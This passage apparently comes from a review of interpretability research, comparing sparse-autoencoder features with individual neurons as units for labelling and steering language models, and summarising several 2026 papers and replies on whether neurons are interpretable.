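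Gur-Arieh and colleagues reduced the problem by adjusting the strength for each feature so that steering always changed the model's next-token predictions by the same amounts. This makes features comparable but doesn't ensure that the activations are normal, since a feature with little natural effect must be steered more strongly to produce the same change.

Switching a feature off avoids extreme values but can miss effects when other features carry the same information. Cho and colleagues removed a feature and then checked the word's rank among the model's predictions at the same layer. With one family of SAEs, LlamaScope, the rank stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of features. With another, GemmaScope, it did so for 62–71% of features on the two Gemma 2 models.

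Those families were trained on different language models, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. But Cho and colleagues also compared two kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, and features for the same words again had different effects. The result of switching off a feature therefore applies to how that SAE divides up the activations, and another SAE might divide the same information differently.

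### Are neurons easier to label?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that labelling would be easier without SAEs. Neurons, the hidden units in a model's feed-forward layers, are part of the model itself. Researchers had largely turned away from them because many activate on apparently unrelated text. In October, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable after all. He estimates that about 90% have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

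Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis. Its evidence includes both what activates neurons and how they connect to each other. For example, a neuron in an old image model responds to both cats and cars, which Cammarata now attributes to a V shape in both. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch.

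*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies on both kinds of evidence. Its tests of neuron descriptions include using them to recognise text that activates the neuron, predict how strongly it activates, and write new text that activates it. Good results on these tests would show that a description captures what activates a neuron, but not how the neuron affects what the model does, which is the same gap as with SAE features.

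Tigges and colleagues also intervened on one Qwen model, keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer on each token and setting the others to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This shows that relatively few neurons matter on any given token, but it doesn't test whether the descriptions of those neurons are correct.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the test on 23 open models and allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so explaining a single prediction would mean examining many more neurons.

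*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, depends less on activating text. Shone and Dunlap interpret each neuron by what it adds to the model's activations, and test their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons are active on unrelated text, because a neuron can make the same contribution in very different contexts.

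One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects have almost nothing in common except the name. But an automated description of the text that activates this neuron doesn't mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons for safety tasks without training on labelled examples. They chose neurons by reading the passages that most activated them, their automated descriptions and the tokens they promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as trained classifiers. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Because Shone and Dunlap used activating text and output tokens together, these results don't show how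 well either would have worked alone.
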